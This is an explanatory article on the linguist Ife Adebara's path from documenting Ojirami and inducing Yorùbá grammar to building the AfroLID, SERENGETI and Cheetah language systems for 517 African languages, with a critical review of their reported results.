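# Ife Adebara: from linguistics to language technology for African languages

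## How did Ife Adebara come to computing from linguistics?

Ife Adebara is a Nigerian-raised computational linguist who builds language technology for African languages. She is known for AfroLID, SERENGETI and Cheetah, three systems that each cover 517 African languages and language varieties, and for her argument that such technology should start from the needs of African communities. She is now an assistant professor at the University of Alberta in Canada, but she began as a linguist, working on a small Nigerian language that had no dictionary or standard spelling.

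Adebara works in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that makes machines analyse, translate or produce human language. In an interview for UBC News' *UBC scholar helping AI overcome its language barrier* (2023), she gave the voice assistant Alexa, Google Translate and the email program that suggests what to write next as examples. Such programs usually learn from very large amounts of text or speech. A low-resource language has too little usable digital text, speech or annotation (labels people add by hand, such as each word's part of speech) to train good programs this way.

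Yorùbá is a low-resource language even though it has more than 30 million speakers in western Nigeria. According to Adebara, this is because most African countries use English, French or Portuguese as their official language, so government, schools and health services keep their records in those languages.

She also told UBC News that at least 80 per cent of African languages are tone languages, in which the pitch of a syllable can change a word's meaning or grammatical role. Her master's thesis, *Using Womb Grammars for Inducing the Grammar of a Subset of Yorùbá Noun Phrases* (2017), gives an example from Yorùbá, which has high, mid and low tones. Written Yorùbá marks the high tone with an acute accent and the low with a grave, and leaves the mid unmarked. *Rá* means "disappear", *rà* means "buy" and *ra* means "rub", so a program that strips out the accents makes the three verbs identical.

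### Ibadan, Birmingham and Simon Fraser

Adebara studied linguistics at the University of Ibadan in Nigeria. As an undergraduate she worked on Ojirami, a minority language of the Akoko Edo area. *Ojirami*, an entry in the online language catalogue Glottolog, places it in the Edoid family. She told the University of British Columbia (UBC) that she compiled the language's first dictionary, proposed its first standard writing system, and analysed some of its morphology, or how its words are built from smaller meaningful parts. She presented the results to the Ojirami community and to a national institute for Nigerian languages.

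Developers of language technology for English can take this groundwork for granted. Whoever proposes an orthography has to find out which sounds distinguish one word from another and give each its own spelling, using symbols that readers will find familiar. Until speakers share a spelling system, there is little consistent text for a computer to process. Adebara used some computing tools in the project and enjoyed them, and she dates her interest in computational linguistics, particularly for low-resource languages, to that work. This is her own recollection, from her years as a doctoral student.

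Ibadan could not take her much further in that direction. Túndé Adégbọlá, who founded the African Languages Technology Initiative (ALT-i) and taught artificial intelligence at the university, said in Global Voices' *Túndé Adégbọlá's work bridges “the language gap of the digital divide for Africa” through technology* (2020) that it still had no formal programme in computational linguistics or NLP. Adebara went abroad and into computer science proper, with a taught master's degree at the University of Birmingham in 2012. (Records of her first degree differ. UBC Linguistics' *Ife Adebara* and Amii's *Ife Adebara*, the profile by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, both give a BA in linguistics, while the title page of her thesis gives a B.Sc. from Ibadan, dated 2009.)

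Adebara did her second master's degree, this time by research, at Simon Fraser University in Canada. She worked there as a research and teaching assistant from September 2014 to August 2017, according to the university's *Ife Adebara to present research as part of the Spring Series Colloquia* (2025). Her senior supervisor was Veronica Dahl, a computer scientist who works on logic and constraint programming, and her other supervisor was Fred Popowich. She defended her thesis on 30 August 2016, though its title page is dated summer 2017.

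The thesis has a chapter on why a language as large as Yorùbá has so few resources. Adebara puts much of the blame on language policy, the rules and practices that decide which languages schools, government and media use. Official Nigerian policy calls for primary schools to use the mother tongue or the language of the surrounding community. In practice, she writes, most schools forbid indigenous languages as "vernacular" and often fine or beat pupils who speak them. Many parents avoid Yorùbá at home because they fear it will spoil their children's English. Her technical question was what a computer could still do for a language in that position.

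### Womb Grammars

Adebara took up grammar induction, the task of working out a language's grammar automatically from examples. Statistical methods for this often learn from a treebank, a collection of sentences that linguists have annotated with their structure, or from the same text in two languages. Adebara knew of no treebank for Yorùbá. Womb Grammars, a method that Dahl and J. E. Miralles had introduced in 2012, needs only a correct grammar of one well-described language (the source), a word list for another language (the target), and a set of correct phrases in the target that includes at least one example of every structure under study. Adebara chose English as the source because linguists have described it thoroughly, and Yorùbá as the target because she is a native speaker with training in linguistics.

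Everything depends on how one writes the source grammar down. A textbook rule such as "noun phrase → determiner, noun" (a determiner is a word like *a* or *the*) packs several claims into one line: which kinds of word may appear, how many of each, and in what order. Womb Grammars builds on an earlier formalism, Property Grammar, which states each of these claims as a separate constraint. Adebara's English grammar for noun phrases used five types:

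- Constituency: the phrase may contain nouns, pronouns, proper nouns, adjectives, determiners and quantifiers (words like *all* and *half*).
- Obligation: it must contain at least one noun, pronoun or proper noun.
- Precedence, written B ≺ C: B comes before C. She entered nine of these, among them determiner ≺ noun and adjective ≺ noun.
- Requirement, written B ⇒ C: if B is present, C must be too. The only one was noun ⇒ determiner.
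- Dependency, written B ∼ C: the two words share features such as number and gender.

Separate constraints help where the two languages differ. Yorùbá puts determiners after the noun and allows more than one, as in *ilé yìí náà* (house, this, the). *Grammar Induction as Automated Transformation between Constraint Solving Models of Language*, a 2016 workshop paper by Adebara and Dahl on the same system, points out that with textbook rules a programmer would have to rewrite every rule that mentions a noun and a determiner together. With separate constraints, the programmer only has to reverse one and delete another.

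The program works in two rounds. In the first, it reads each Yorùbá phrase, looks up the words, and tests the resulting string of categories against every English constraint that applies to it. Their example is *ìwé pupa kan* (book, red, a), meaning "a red book", which the program reads as noun, adjective, determiner. Constituency, obligation and requirement succeed because all three categories are permitted, there is a noun, and the noun has its determiner. But the order is wrong for English, so three constraints fail: determiner ≺ noun, determiner ≺ adjective and adjective ≺ noun. A phrase with the same structure in the thesis, *aṣọ kékeré kan* (dress, small, a), produced the same three ordering failures.

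An ordinary parser would reject the phrase at this point. Here the failures are useful because the phrase is known to be good Yorùbá, so the fault must lie in the English constraints. But one phrase isn't enough to correct them, because it shows only that Yorùbá doesn't require the English order, and the language might allow both. The second round therefore checks how each constraint did across the whole set of phrases. The program keeps any constraint that succeeded wherever it applied, and reverses any ordering that failed wherever it applied. If the results are mixed, it searches for a feature of the words that correlates with success or failure. If it finds one, it keeps the constraint with that feature as a condition. Otherwise it drops the constraint.

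Adebara ran this on 45 phrases, and the thesis includes an example of each outcome. The counts below are for word pairs, except in the last row, which is for nouns.

| English constraint | Succeeded | Failed | Outcome for Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|
| quantifier ≺ pronoun | 5 | 0 | kept |
| determiner ≺ noun | 0 | 14 | reversed |
| pronoun ≺ noun | 10 | 2 | made conditional |
| adjective ≺ noun | 8 | 19 | made conditional |
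| noun ⇒ determiner | 14 | 24 | deleted |

(The appendix prints the second result the wrong way round, as "determiner precedes noun in all 14 relevant phrases". The parses above it record fourteen failures, and the main text states the Yorùbá order correctly. The slip seems to come from the code, where the routine for orderings that always fail prints the two categories without swapping them.)

### What she changed for Yorùbá

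The original Womb Grammars recorded only failures and assumed that any constraint that had not failed held. This is fast, but it doesn't work when an ordering holds for some words and not others, because a single counterexample removes the constraint. In Yorùbá, for example, most adjectives follow the noun, but *òkú* ("dead") always comes before it, as in *òkú ẹran* ("dead meat"). Adebara therefore made the program record successes as well as failures, along with the features of the words involved, and use these records to derive conditional constraints. Adebara and Dahl accept that the extra testing slows the program somewhat, but argue that the gain in accuracy is worth it.

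She also added person, definiteness, a finer word type (such as colour or size) and tone to the program's description of each word, which in earlier versions covered only number and gender. The entry for *tútù* ("cold"), for example, now includes its tone pattern, high-low. Yorùbá marks plurals with separate words, as in *àwọn ọmọ* (they, child) for "children", so the program now updates a noun's number from the neighbouring words before parsing. It can also discover word orders that were not in the English grammar, and it found three, including that a proper noun precedes its adjective.

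It is hard to say how much the tones contributed. The program attached four sets of conditions to its mixed orderings, and each set lists a tone pattern along with other features. But in a word list this small, each set describes exactly one word. The condition on pronouns, which picks out *àwọn* ("they"), is a good one, because in the input *àwọn* always precedes the noun, while the shortened form *wọn* follows it. The two conditions on adjectives pick out a word for "plenty" and a word for "poor", but miss *òkú*, which also stands only before its noun. The condition on quantifiers is worse. It picks out *gbogbo* ("all") as the quantifier that precedes nouns, although *gbogbo* appears on both sides (*gbogbo aṣọ*, "all dress", but *ìgbà gbogbo*, "time all"), while *ìdajì* ("half") always comes first. When the program finds no feature that appears in all of the successes, it uses one that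 appears in some of them, and a rule reached that way may be little more than a description of one example.

### How well the result held up

Adebara checked the induced grammar against a conventional grammar of the same Yorùbá noun phrases and against published descriptions of Yorùbá, chiefly the grammars by Ayọ̀ Bámgbóṣé (1966) and Ọladele Awóbùlúyí (1978). She wrote the conventional grammar herself, and three other linguists, Demola Lewis, Samuel Akinbo and Túndé Adégbọlá, extended it. Native speakers with no training in linguistics judged whether the phrases it generated sounded right.

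They agreed on most points. All six word categories occur in Yorùbá noun phrases, and every phrase has a noun, pronoun or proper noun. A noun can stand without a determiner, so *ọmọ* ("child") is a complete phrase by itself, and deleting the requirement was correct. Both the conventional grammar and the literature allow an adjective to come before or after a noun. The exception was dependency. The program inferred from ten cases out of ten that quantifiers and nouns share their features. Adebara could not confirm this from the literature, although according to one published account, a noun takes on the plural number of a quantifier beside it.

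Adebara judged this agreement by inspection. The thesis reports no accuracy score and no separate test on phrases set aside for that purpose. She also contributed to every part of the experiment, including the English constraints, the Yorùbá phrases and the grammar she checked them against. That seems fair enough for what she calls a proof of concept, but it leaves open whether the method would work on a language like Ojirami, which has no published grammars and where someone would first have to know which phrases are representative.

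The system was also small in scope, handling a subset of noun phrases and no verbs or sentences. Adebara typed in the word list by hand, and she recognised that this would make it difficult to use a large body of text. She mostly left for later the sound changes that carry grammatical information in Yorùbá, such as the loss of a vowel where two words meet. Where neighbouring sounds merge, she entered the word twice.

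The method does not learn from data the way the systems she is known for do. She went to UBC for her doctorate, the only place she had found that would readily support her in linguistics and computer science together.

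## What did she study and argue during her doctorate at the University of British Columbia?

Adebara earned her doctorate in the Cognitive Systems programme of UBC's linguistics department. Her supervisor, Muhammad Abdul-Mageed, works in both linguistics and the School of Information. He leads a research group on NLP and deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data). Adebara told UBC that she had been presenting parts of her work at the university since 2018.

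Adebara first planned to work on six African languages, though her proposal to UBC's Public Scholars Initiative, "Inclusive by Design", names only five: Akan, Hausa, Swahili, Yorùbá and Zulu. She wanted to find out how far methods built for well-resourced languages can be adapted to others, what linguistic knowledge can do where there is no labelled data, and how language policy can help. She planned to gather text from the web, social media and local media, clean it, and begin annotating it with linguistic rules. She would then use the data to build translation systems, part-of-speech taggers and other basic tools, which she estimated would help about 242 million people. ALT-i, Túndé Adégbọlá's organisation in Nigeria, was to help collect and annotate the data.

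The dissertation covers 517 languages. Three of its chapters present AfroLID, which identifies the language of a text, and two pretrained language models, SERENGETI and Cheetah (models first trained on large amounts of unlabelled text and then adapted to particular tasks). The larger number of languages changed the kind of work she could do. One doctoral student cannot write annotation rules for hundreds of languages, but a neural network can learn from unlabelled text in all of them together. No chapter is devoted to the annotation rules she had planned.

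She did much of this work with other members of the group. She wrote the AfroLID and SERENGETI papers with Abdul-Mageed, AbdelRahim Elmadany and Alcides Alcoba Inciarte. She also worked on two papers with Wei-Rui Chen as first author, one about accent marks and one about ChatGPT.

### The case for Afrocentric NLP

Adebara set out the reasoning behind the project in *Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages* (Adebara and Abdul-Mageed, 2022), a paper for the Association for Computational Linguistics meeting in Dublin. She and Abdul-Mageed argue that researchers have developed language technology mostly in Western societies, for those societies' needs and with methods that suit their languages. They propose an alternative, Afrocentric NLP, in which the needs of African communities determine which technologies people build and how they build, evaluate and deploy them.

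As part of their argument, they point to three linguistic features that are common in Africa and largely absent from the ten languages NLP researchers study most: tone, vowel harmony and serial verbs.

Their main example of tone is a set of five Yorùbá words that differ only in pitch: *igbá* ("calabash"), *igba* ("two hundred"), *ìgbà* ("time"), *ìgbá* ("garden egg", a kind of aubergine) and *igbà* ("rope"). Tone can also mark grammatical distinctions. In Akan, *Ama dá ha* means "Ama sleeps here" and *Ama dà ha* means "Ama is sleeping here". Standard Hausa spelling does not mark tone, so "he went", "he may go" and "he should go" can be spelled the same way.

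Spelling systems that mark tone also cause difficulties. In some, including Yorùbá's, writers mark the tone a word has after neighbouring words have altered it. One word then has several spellings, which leaves a program with fewer examples of each. Other systems keep the spelling constant, which helps with text but makes it harder to match writing to speech. In Karaboro, a language of Burkina Faso, a hyphen at the end of a word marks the tone of the plural, as in *sààpjé* ("rabbit") and *sàápjé-* ("rabbits"). Many programmers strip out punctuation when they clean text, and here they would remove grammatical information without noticing.

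Vowel harmony requires the vowels in a word to agree in some respect, such as whether the speaker pushes the root of the tongue forward. Since this excludes certain combinations, a spelling checker could use it to catch mistakes. Adebara and Abdul-Mageed suggest this as a line of research but do not test it.

A serial verb construction joins two or more verbs, without a word like "and", to describe what English often treats as one action. "Believe" in Yorùbá is *gbà gbọ́* (receive, hear), and the object goes in the middle, so "believe it" is *gbà á gbọ́* (receive, it, hear). A bilingual dictionary that pairs single words cannot represent this, and neither can a test that checks whether a model has matched each English word to one Yorùbá word. (Their other two examples are weaker. They gloss "borrow" as "receive credit" and "pinch" as "cut with fingernails", and neither gloss contains a second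 verb.)

### Does removing the tone marks matter?

In the paper's one experiment, Adebara and Abdul-Mageed trained translation systems for Yorùbá and for Bambara, a tone language of Mali, on text with its accent marks and on the same text without them. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

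| Direction | BLEU with marks | BLEU without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Yorùbá to English | 38.57 | 12.76 |
| English to Yorùbá | 32.95 | 11.51 |
| Bambara to English | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| English to Bambara | 1.07 | 1.34 |

They conclude that removing tone makes translation from Yorùbá much worse but has a negligible effect on translation from Bambara. The Bambara conclusion is hard to accept, because a score of 1.61 means the system could barely translate at all, so the score had little room to fall. The Yorùbá system was trained on about 31,000 Bible verses, while the Bambara one was trained on about 11,000 short dictionary sentences, with less than a tenth as many English words.

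The Yorùbá drop is very large, but it comes from one corpus, and they don't report what kind of translation model they used. Their scripts removed "diacritics", which in Yorùbá can also mean the dots under *ẹ*, *ọ* and *ṣ* that distinguish letters rather than tones. If the scripts removed the dots too, the missing tone marks account for only part of the drop.

*Interplay of Machine Translation, Diacritics, and Diacritization* (Chen, Adebara and Abdul-Mageed, 2024), a larger study by the same group, compared translation into English from 55 languages with and without their diacritics and found almost no difference. With about 5,000 training verses, the 36 African languages averaged 3.32 BLEU with diacritics and 3.39 without. For the nine European languages with a million training sentences, the averages were 24.49 and 24.21. Training a model to restore missing diacritics while it learned to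 translate improved translation when data was scarce, doubling or tripling the score in some languages, but made it worse when data was plentiful.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the surrounding words usually make the meaning clear, or that real ambiguity is too rare to affect an average. David Adelani's dissertation, *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025), also raises the possibility that translation systems could learn to interpret unmarked Yorùbá from context. This does not settle the Yorùbá case, because the study's 36 African languages did not include Yorùbá or Bambara, and their scores were again close to the lowest possible. The European languages in the study do not use their marks for tone as Yorùbá does. Removing marks may also affect Yorùbá more than most languages. *Yo-ByT5* (2026), a paper on restoring Yorùbá marks automatically, cites a count in which 32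 per cent of unmarked word forms had two or more valid readings. Finding out how much of the drop is real would require repeating the 2022 experiment with tone marks and underdots removed separately.

### From language policy to data

The political half of the 2022 paper, headed "No Literacy, No NLP", extends the complaint about Nigerian schools in Adebara's master's thesis to the whole continent. Governments decide which languages schools teach, and this affects who learns to read and write them. Language technology depends on those people to write text, compile dictionaries and annotate data, so a policy that keeps a language out of school eventually leaves programmers without the material they need.

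The first steps are well supported. Of the 56 countries and territories in Adebara and Abdul-Mageed's survey, 17 have an Indigenous national language, but 14 of those still have a foreign language as their main official language. They cite education research which found that many educated Africans cannot read or write their own languages, and that schools lack the teachers and materials to change this even where official policy is favourable.

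They can also describe how data in African languages is lost or never created. Many broadcasters read the news in both local languages and a foreign one but archive only the foreign-language version. Nigeria recognises three of its 512 languages regionally but keeps its official records only in English. Most keyboards lack tone symbols, and most Africans post on social media in foreign languages.

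The claim that official status itself brings resources rests on a correlation. Adebara and Abdul-Mageed use a scale by Pratik Joshi and colleagues that ranks languages by how much digital data they have. Of 578 African languages, 542 are in the bottom class, which Joshi and colleagues call the "left-behinds". The other 36 all have some official or educational role or are used for communication between groups.

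That is what one would expect if policy produced data, but size could explain it as well. A language with tens of millions of speakers is more likely to win official status, and also more likely to attract newspapers, software companies and researchers. "Wider communication" describes how people use a language and need not involve any government decision. The paper mentions in a footnote that some languages without official status have millions of native speakers. Comparing these with recognised languages of similar size would be a fair test, but the authors do not attempt it. (Adebara returned to policy and data in a 2025 study of model performance.)

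Text can also appear without state support. By the paper's count, parts of the Bible exist in more than 1,000 African languages, far more than have official status anywhere. But religious translation produces only one kind of text, which is no substitute for a language's own news, science and conversation. Policy seems to matter a great deal for the amount and variety of text in a language, but less for whether any exists.

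### Bad data and what to do about it

Some of the existing data is wrong. The paper cites an audit by Julia Kreutzer and colleagues of 205 datasets involving African languages, which found at least 15 that were completely erroneous and 82 with wrong or ambiguous language labels. Jesujoba Alabi and colleagues had estimated that 135,000 of the 150,000 entries in a widely used Yorùbá word list belonged to other languages. Adebara and Abdul-Mageed checked by hand the Yorùbá portion of FLORES-101, a translation benchmark (a fixed collection of test data). They found incorrect tone marks at a rate of 12.4 per cent and spelling errors at 5.29 per cent, which would lower the score of a model that translated perfectly into Yorùbá.

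This part of the paper is the best documented and leads most directly to Adebara's later work. Collecting clean text in a language from the web requires reliably identifying which pages are in that language. The paper's recommendations include building language identification tools for African languages, which Adebara did the same year with AfroLID.

Other recommendations are aimed at governments and broadcasters. Schools should teach Indigenous languages beyond the first few years, with money for teachers and materials, and public bodies should use these languages and archive what they produce in them. Researchers should work with linguists and native speakers, inspect large samples of data by hand, and get consent from the communities the data comes from, since governments and others could use it for surveillance.

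They would prioritize tools for health and education. This is a sensible choice, but it is their own. The paper's central principle is that communities should decide what technology to build, yet it includes no survey or consultation on what any community wants.

In 2023 Adebara told UBC News that she was trying to persuade African governments to use African languages for official business. She said that many people who speak no foreign language cannot use current technology, and that leaving them out also skews the data that models learn from. She also thought that technology was pushing languages towards extinction, because people who feel they must use it put more effort into the languages it supports and less into their own. She compared the death of a language to the death of a species, because the knowledge the language carries is lost with it. In UBC Language Sciences' *Member Spotlight*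 (2023), she argued that tools in people's mother tongues would help keep those languages alive.

If she is right about the pressure to switch languages, the shortage of data makes itself worse, because speakers who switch also stop writing in their old language. She gave no figures for this, and the effect of technology would be hard to separate from that of schools and parents, whom she had blamed in her thesis.

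She also told UBC News that ChatGPT had minimal knowledge of about 20 languages besides English. Later that year, Chen, Adebara and colleagues (2023) tested whether ChatGPT could identify the language of a text, using 670 languages, in *Fumbling in Babel*. GPT-4 did very well on 100 languages and scored zero on 382. On the 517 African languages covered by AfroLID, GPT-4's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 0 to 100) was 4.79, against 89.04 for AfroLID. However, AfroLID had the advantage of choosing from a fixed list and being tested on sentences from its own dataset. These results are for 2023 models and are weak evidence about current ones.

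### A yam, the yam, some yams

The dissertation also includes a much narrower study of a single point of Yorùbá grammar, which Adebara wrote with Abdul-Mageed and Miikka Silfverberg, a computational linguist in the same department. They released a first version, *Translating the Unseen?*, in 2021.

A bare noun is a noun without an article or similar word. *Bàbá ra iṣu* (father, buy, yam) can mean that father bought a yam, the yam, some yams or the yams, so a translator working into English has to choose from the context. If the speaker has already mentioned the thing, or there is only one of it, like the sun, the English noun takes "the". With a verb that describes a state, such as "love", the noun can refer to a whole class, so *ọmọ fẹ́ràn ajá* (child, love, dog) means "children love dogs". Articles are also difficult for Yorùbá speakers learning English, who tend to leave them out before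 singular nouns, according to the linguistics paper *Analyzing Yorùbá Bare Nouns as DP*.

In *Linguistically-Motivated Yorùbá-English Machine Translation*, Adebara, Abdul Mageed and Silfverberg (2022) studied how well translation systems make this choice. They matched a modern Yorùbá Bible with the English New International Version, verse by verse, which gave them about 38,000 pairs. The Yorùbá text kept 16 verses that the English had moved to footnotes, so they put those verses back into the English text. They used 80 per cent of the pairs for training and split the rest equally between tuning and testing.

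They compared three systems. The first was a statistical system that built translations from phrase pairs, using probabilities estimated from the training text. The second was a BiLSTM, a neural network that reads a sentence in both directions. The third was a transformer, the newer neural design behind today's large language models, which can use every other word in a sentence when it processes each word. A linguist who was a native Yorùbá speaker then sorted the translations of 100 test sentences, which contained 236 bare nouns, into five types. The correct answers were 103 definite singulars ("the yam"), 46 indefinite singulars, 43 generics, 35 definite plurals and 9 indefinite plurals.

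The transformer did best on every type except indefinite plurals. The statistical system did best on those, but there were only nine examples, so the result could easily be chance. All three systems were best at definite singulars, the most common type, and poor at indefinites. In a separate test, the researchers chose ten common nouns, including the words for "town", "book" and "king", and checked every bare use of them in the test data.

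| System | BLEU | Bare uses of ten nouns translated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 33.01 | 59.12% |
| BiLSTM | 33.44 | 63.83% |
| Transformer | 37.93 | 67.85% |

Adebara and colleagues began with the worry that BLEU is too coarse to detect distinctions like these, and their results only partly support it. BLEU ranked the three systems in the same order as the noun test did, but it gave the statistical system and the BiLSTM almost equal scores, although they were nearly five percentage points apart on the nouns. The paper reports a positive correlation between the two measures, but with three systems this means only that the order was the same.

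The study's design also limited how well any system could do. All three translated one sentence at a time, so they had no access to whether an earlier verse had mentioned a particular book or town, which is one of the main clues Yorùbá speakers use. The linguist who decided on the right answers did consider the earlier text. An error on such a noun may therefore come from missing context, and the study does not separate these errors from those where the sentence contained the answer.

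Some of the errors they list are plain mistranslations. For example, the transformer translated a proverb about casting lots to settle disputes as "the snow finish quarreling". Other errors are debatable. The English Bible says Hiram sent "the king" 120 talents of gold, and the transformer wrote "him" instead. They counted this as a missing word, though a reader who knew the context might accept it. They acknowledge that the Yorùbá Bible is itself a translation, and recommend repeating the work with text originally written in Yorùbá.

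Still, the study required a speaker who knows the grammar and can explain why a translation is wrong, and her work on hundreds of languages could not provide one. The study is the seventh of eight chapters in Adebara's dissertation, *Towards Afrocentric natural language processing* (2024), after an introduction, a survey of African languages, the Afrocentric argument and the three systems, and before a short look at future work. She defended the dissertation on 23 January 2024, according to UBC Linguistics' *Ife successfully defended her dissertation* (2024).

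## How do AfroLID, SERENGETI and Cheetah work, and how well did they perform?

Adebara's dissertation includes three systems. AfroLID identifies the language of a text. SERENGETI analyses text, for example by finding the names of people and places. Cheetah writes text, such as translations and summaries. All three cover the same 517 languages and varieties, though some of these, such as Twi and Akan, could be counted as one language.

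### AfroLID

Existing language identifiers covered few African languages and were unreliable on those, so Adebara, Elmadany and colleagues (2022) gathered the training text for *AfroLID* by hand. They followed references in research papers, looked for newspapers in all 54 African countries, and took text from blogs, web forums, government and health documents, religious books and existing databases.

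This gave them 100 million sentences in 528 languages, and they kept the 517 languages with at least 2,000 sentences. For each language, they randomly chose up to 5,000 sentences for training, 50 for tuning and 100 for testing. Native speakers of 13 languages, including Yorùbá, Hausa, Swahili and Zulu, checked samples and agreed almost perfectly with the labels. For the other 504 languages, the team had to rely on the sources' own labels.

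AfroLID is a transformer with about 200 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and its output is one of 517 language labels. The team left accents in place, since 295 of the languages use them. They tried three ways of dividing up the text. Single characters gave an F1 score of 81.20 on the test set and whole words gave 89.04. The best method, at 95.95, was byte-pair encoding, which starts from characters and repeatedly joins the pair that most often occurs together. Common words then stay whole, while rare ones break into reusable pieces. (Chen and colleagues also gave 89.04 as AfroLID's score in their comparison with GPT-4, so they may have quoted the weaker, whole-word version.)

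F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) using the formula F1 = 2PR/(P + R). For Zulu, precision is the share of the sentences a program labels as Zulu that are Zulu, and recall is the share of the Zulu sentences that it finds. Suppose a test contains 100 Zulu sentences, and a program labels 80 sentences as Zulu, 60 of them correctly. Then P is 60/80, or 0.75, and R is 60/100, or 0.6. F1 is 0.9/1.35, or about 0.67, which becomes 67 on the scale used here. AfroLID's overall score is the average of its 517 separate scores, so a small language counts as much as a large one.

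AfroLID scored 100 on 128 languages and below 90 on 34. The abstract gives the average as 95.89, and the paper does not explain the difference. On the 88 languages it shares with Franc, an older identifier, AfroLID averaged 91.63 and Franc 74.81. AfroLID did better on 76 of them and about equally well on five. The test favoured AfroLID because the sentences came from the same collection as its training text, while Franc was trained on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

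The results were less clear against programs that cover only a few African languages, mostly larger ones. The paper reports that AfroLID won in eight of 16 languages, but its printed scores show six wins and a tie in 17. On Zulu, AfroLID scored 50, while CLD3, which covers 13 African languages, scored 89. This is partly because AfroLID covers more languages. It has to tell Zulu apart from close relatives such as Xhosa, Swati and Ndebele, while a program without labels for some of those languages cannot mistake Zulu for them. Adebara and colleagues found that about 70 per cent of the errors on ten South African languages were confusions with another of the ten, and a further 16 per cent were confusions with related varieties in neighbouring countries.

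AfroLID also did much worse on tweets. The team took a random million tweets sent in Africa and kept the 6,940 whose language Twitter's software could not identify. AfroLID assigned these to 242 languages, and native speakers checked the labels for three of the languages. Of 333 tweets labelled Hausa, 105 were Hausa and 18 were mixed. Of 16 labelled Yorùbá, seven were right and two were mixed, and of 28 labelled Nigerian Pidgin, two were right and one was mixed. These were difficult tweets, and AfroLID has no label for English, French or "none of these", so it labels every text as an African language.

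*SERENGETI* (Adebara, Elmadany and colleagues, 2022) reports that, on tweets whose languages were already known, AfroLID scored 97 for Amharic and 96 for Swahili, but 56 for Nigerian Pidgin and 46 for Igbo. It had scored 97 for Igbo on its own test set. The training text probably explains much of this. The team drew on many kinds of source, but *AFROSCOPE* (Kwon, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed, 2026) later found that 94.7 per cent of AfroLID's sentences were religious, mostly from Bible translations. Scripture contains little of the slang, abbreviation and English that people mix into tweets.

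### SERENGETI

SERENGETI is a pretrained language model, so its first stage of training needs no annotators. The correct answers come from the text itself. If a program hides a word, for example, that word is the correct answer. Training on many languages at once also helps the model with languages that have little text, because it can use what it has learned from related languages.

Adebara and colleagues used 42 gigabytes of text, about 40 of them in the 517 African languages and the rest from Wikipedia in ten widely spoken languages, including English, French and Arabic. They tried two training objectives. The first trains the model to identify which words in a sentence are substitutes, such as "river" in "the farmer sold the river". The second trains it to predict missing words, as in "the farmer sold the ___".

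They trained two models on the first objective, with vocabularies of 110,000 and 250,000 word pieces, and one on the second, predicting words. The word-prediction model, which they named SERENGETI, did best, averaging 82.44 against 79.45 and 79.87 for the other two. This does not show that predicting words is the better objective, because the models also differed in how long they trained, how many sentences they processed at a time and how they split words.

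These averages come from AfroNLU, a benchmark the team built from existing datasets. Its tasks include finding names, labelling parts of speech, grouping words into phrases, sorting news stories by topic, judging whether a review is positive, and answering questions in Swahili.

| Model | African languages in training | AfroNLU average (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| SERENGETI | 517 | 82.44 |
| Afro-XLMR | 17 | 81.09 |
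| AfriBERTa | 11 | 80.37 |
| mBERT | 4 | 77.85 |
| XLM-R | 8 | 76.91 |

The abstract gives SERENGETI's average as 82.27. Its lead over Afro-XLMR is small, and about half of it comes from one dataset for finding names in Yorùbá, where SERENGETI scored 71.25 and Afro-XLMR 58.48. SERENGETI came first on eight of the 20 datasets in the average, and the team's other two models came first on three more.

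Other models scored highest on the remaining nine. Afro-XLMR was best on three of the eight name-finding datasets and on sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin. AfriBERTa, which was trained on less than one gigabyte of text, was best on Kirundi news, Yorùbá film reviews, and the topics of Hausa and Yorùbá headlines. The older mBERT was best at answering Swahili questions, scoring 83.40 against SERENGETI's 80.01.

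SERENGETI's training text covers 517 languages, but that number doesn't measure how well the model handles them. AfroNLU's ordinary tasks cover about 30 languages (the paper gives both 28 and 32), many of which the rival models also covered. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence of how well SERENGETI handles the hundreds of languages that only it covered.

SERENGETI's training text included Southern Ndebele and Swati. Afro-XLMR's did not, though it included their relatives Zulu and Xhosa. On the South African datasets, SERENGETI was better at finding names in both Ndebele (77.13 to 75.26) and Swati (73.37 to 72.35), but Afro-XLMR was better at grouping Swati words into phrases (84.73 to 83.45). Including a language seems to help only a little when the model has already been trained on a close relative. It might help more when there is no such relative, but the benchmark lacks the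 data to test this.

Language identification was the only task on which the team tested all 517 languages. After being adapted to this task, SERENGETI scored 97.41 on AfroLID's test set, slightly above AfroLID. The improvement was much larger on tweets, where the score for Igbo rose from 46 to 95.28 and the score for Nigerian Pidgin from 56 to 77.73. These gains are a good reason to pretrain on more text and more varied text, although some of the benefit may have come from adding English.

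Native speakers again inspected text in only 13 languages. The team could not check the rest for errors, bias or hateful content, and advised people to test the model for these problems before using it.

### Cheetah

SERENGETI can label a sentence but is not built to write one. In *Cheetah*, Adebara, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed (2024) built a model with an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that produces new text. They trained its roughly 580 million parameters on 42 gigabytes of text in the same number of African languages as SERENGETI.

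During training, a program removes 15 per cent of the word pieces in each passage and puts a single marker wherever one or more neighbouring pieces are missing. For example, the model might receive "The trader carried BLANK of yams to the market in Ibadan before sunrise" and have to produce "two baskets". The marker doesn't show how many words are missing, so the model has to predict the length as well as the content. The team then trained the model further for each task, such as translation.

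They tested Cheetah on AfroNLG, another benchmark they created, which has 67 test sets for translation, summarizing, writing headlines, paraphrasing, answering questions and filling in missing words. They compared it with mT5 and mT0, two multilingual models that each cover about a dozen African languages, and with AfriTeVa and Afri-MT5, which were built for African languages. The table shows some of the results. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with one written by a person, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent.

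| Task | Measure | Cheetah | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Swahili (news) | BLEU | 28.11 | 23.20 (mT5) |
| English to Yorùbá | BLEU | 7.83 | 5.42 (mT0) |
| English to Lingala | BLEU | 9.64 | 15.98 (mT0) |
| French to Ghomálá' | BLEU | 0.28 | 0.96 (AfriTeVa) |
| Summaries, ten languages | ROUGE-L | 24.86 | 22.31 (mT0) |
| Answering questions in Swahili | F1 | 71.98 | 79.84 (mT0) |
| Filling in one missing word piece | BLEU | 13.98 | 13.61 (mT0) |
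| Filling in one or more | BLEU | 7.07 | 2.66 (mT5) |

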